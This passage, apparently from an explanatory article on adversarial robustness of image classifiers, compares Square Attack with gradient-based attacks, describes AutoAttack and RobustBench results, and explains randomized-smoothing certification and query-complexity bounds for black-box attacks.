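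Other networks have gradients that are large but misleading, because the loss is rough close to the picture. The gradient describes how the loss changes over a vanishingly small distance, but the loss may behave differently over the distance an attacker has to cover. Random search isn't affected in the same way because it compares the margin at two points some distance apart. Black-box attacks that estimate gradients from tiny steps can still be misled.

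Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated the difference on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They attacked it with ℓ2-bounded changes instead and gave each black-box attack 10,000 queries. The table shows the network's robust accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | ℓ2 limit 2.0 | ℓ2 limit 2.5 | ℓ2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 1 random start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
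| Gradient attack, 100 random starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 2.5, an attacker with full access to the weights and 100 attempts per digit would have concluded that the network resists attack on 36.0% of digits. A single run of Square Attack showed that the true figure is at most 2.4%.

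SimBA and SignHunter don't use gradients either, and they did badly. SimBA's best step size in this test was 0.5, so 25 steps used up the whole limit of 2.5. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which is only 0.09 with 784 pixels and a limit of 2.5. The network's training had covered changes more than three times as large. A gradient-free search therefore also has to try the right kinds of change to succeed.

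Adversarial training did make the network robust to the perturbations it had trained on, but it remained very weak against others. Within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 used in training, 50 runs of Square Attack per digit left an accuracy of 88.25%, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack.

On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, a gradient attack with one random start left two other defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, with accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6%. With 10,000 starts, the same attack cut these to 4.1% and 5.0%. Square Attack cut them to 6.1% and 2.6% in a single run.

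### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Croce and Hein built Square Attack into AutoAttack, which has become the standard test of robustness. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail:

- A gradient attack raises the usual training loss and adjusts its own step size.
- A second gradient attack uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. In its basic form, this loss is the negative margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.
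- FAB, another white-box attack, looks for the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

In tests on 49 networks whose answers contain no randomness, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the network's makers had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

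The table shows why one attack isn't enough. It gives each network's accuracy under each attack. Networks are labeled by the first author of the paper that introduced them.

| Network | No attack | Gradient, usual loss | Gradient, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon (2019), CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Xiao (2020), CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
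| Pang (2020), CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan (2020), CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Madry (2018), MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on Xiao's network and on all nine MNIST networks, but the weakest on Chan's network. Testing Chan's network only with random search would have given a robust accuracy of 71.4%, when the true figure is at most 0.3%. The network evidently had adversarial examples close to nearly every picture, and 5,000 queries weren't enough to find most of them.

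Randomness in a defence makes random search an even less reliable test of robustness. One CIFAR-10 defence with a random component had 82.4% accuracy on unmodified images. Square Attack reduced this only to 78.6%, even though it averaged 20 of the model's outputs before each decision, while a gradient attack that averaged 20 gradients before each step reduced it to 48.8%. A service that defeats random search by adding noise may therefore still have a decision boundary close to many of the images it classifies.

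AutoAttack can't prove robustness either. Salvatore and colleagues point out that any robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound, because someone may still find a stronger attack.

### The most robust classifiers so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained entries with ordinary networks. The table shows the leading entry in each category in July 2026. The fourth column is robust accuracy divided by accuracy without an attack.

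| Pictures and limit | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Correct pictures that survive | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 80% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 91% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 60% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 79% | 91.0% |

(CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.) This is a real achievement, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 0% at the same ℓ∞ limit. But the ImageNet limit of 4/255 is less than a third of the 0.05 that most tests of Square Attack use, so these networks would score lower than 62.1% in those tests.

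Robust networks also make many more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which hurts users who never face an attacker. Bunzel found that on ImageNet they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

The newest entry on RobustBench dates from 2024. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reported a CIFAR-10 network with 75.0% robust accuracy, almost the same as the leader's, and 95.8% accuracy without an attack. The network lost less ordinary accuracy than the leader but needed a great deal of training.

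Bartoldson and colleagues report that with a ten-step attack inside the training loop, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust networks also need far more data. They trained their best network, which has a robust accuracy of 74%, on 300 million artificial pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Wu, Song and colleagues trained for the equivalent of 10,000 passes on a cluster of Google's AI chips. At their reported speed, that takes about 43 hours if each pass covers 50,000 pictures, and the pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet recipes reduce the computation by using weaker attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes three robust ImageNet networks trained for 300 passes with a three-step attack.

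More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, and that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their own training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their best network took. This prediction is very uncertain because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method would change it.

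They also showed attacked pictures to people, who agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time. In the other cases, the perturbation had changed what the picture seemed to show, so the picture no longer met the definition of an adversarial example. The human test was small, and the pictures came from attacks on one very robust network. But if the estimate is right, the best networks should be compared with a ceiling of about 90% at this perturbation limit, and a score of 75% is about 15 points below human performance.

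### Certified robustness

Failed attacks don't prove that a classifier is robust, and querying it can't always prove this either. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) proves that even for some simple kinds of classifier, no finite number of label queries is always enough to certify robustness. The region the classifier gets wrong can be so small that it lies between the points the user has checked.

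Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by building a new classifier whose label can't change so abruptly. The service takes any classifier, adds random noise to the picture many times, and returns the label that comes up most often. Each number in the noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability of at least p under this noise, with p above ½, no perturbation shorter than

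R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this form of the guarantee in 2019. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Among all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most when the cloud moves is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
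3. For that region, the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point.
4. This stays above one half, so the label still wins, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 1.16 when p = 0.99. The guarantee covers every attack within that ℓ2 distance, including future ones.

Making the radius much larger is hard. The service has to estimate p from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Raising σ helps only while the classifier can still recognise the picture, and σ = 0.5 already shifts a typical colour value by half its range. Certifying a picture also takes thousands of runs of the network, while an ordinary prediction takes one.

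On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures as correct within a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying each copy. A radius of 0.5 is larger than the minimal distance for most pictures on an ordinary network, but it is a tenth of the usual ℓ2 limit for attacks. It is even smaller relative to an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1 in a 224 × 224 picture. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training for large perturbations on CIFAR-10.

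A certificate slows random search even beyond its radius. If r* is at least 1, the linear model predicts that an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 5 needs about 14,000 queries.

### Could an unpredictable boundary be enough?

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, studied how many queries an attacker needs to find adversarial examples when a classifier does have them nearby. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the true labels and the training method, but not the training examples. The attacker may ask for q labels and must then commit to a rule that specifies a perturbation, up to a given ℓ2 length, for every input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible perturbations would.

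They proved that an attacker who may fail with probability at most κ needs at least

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / P )

queries. To define P, imagine training the classifier again and again on new random examples. P is the largest share of the resulting classifiers that any single rule can successfully attack. The proof is a matter of counting:

1. With two classes, each query has two possible answers, so q queries can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different rules.
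2. Each rule works on at most a share P of the possible classifiers, so together they work on at most 2^q × P.
3. This has to be at least 1 − κ, and solving for q gives the bound.

If no rule works on more than one in a million classifiers and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Because this bound is logarithmic, guaranteeing that the attacker needs at least 1,000 queries would require a P of about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

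Some classifiers do reach such values. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so an attacker who learns its boundary in one place learns almost nothing about its boundary far away. For points on two parallel lines, Głuch and Urbanke proved that the number of queries an attacker needs is proportional to the number of training examples. For a simple network that separates concentric spheres, like the one Gilmer and colleagues studied, they derived a bound proportional to the number of dimensions.

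These results don't protect a service against SimBA or Square Attack. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker needs a rule for all inputs, while a random-search attacker picks one picture and makes every query near it. A boundary can be unpredictable across the whole space and still be easy to find from a particular picture. The bound also assumes the classifier returns only one of two labels. If it returns a 32-bit score, each answer can take 2³² values, and the same counting argument gives a bound 32 times smaller.

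The boundaries of practical networks probably aren't unpredictable enough either. Adversarial examples made on one network often fool another, as in the CIFAR-10 test by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. Their two networks were trained on the same images, which Głuch and Urbanke's attacker wouldn't know. But if perturbations transfer nearly as well between networks trained on different images, one rule works on a large share of the possible classifiers, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.
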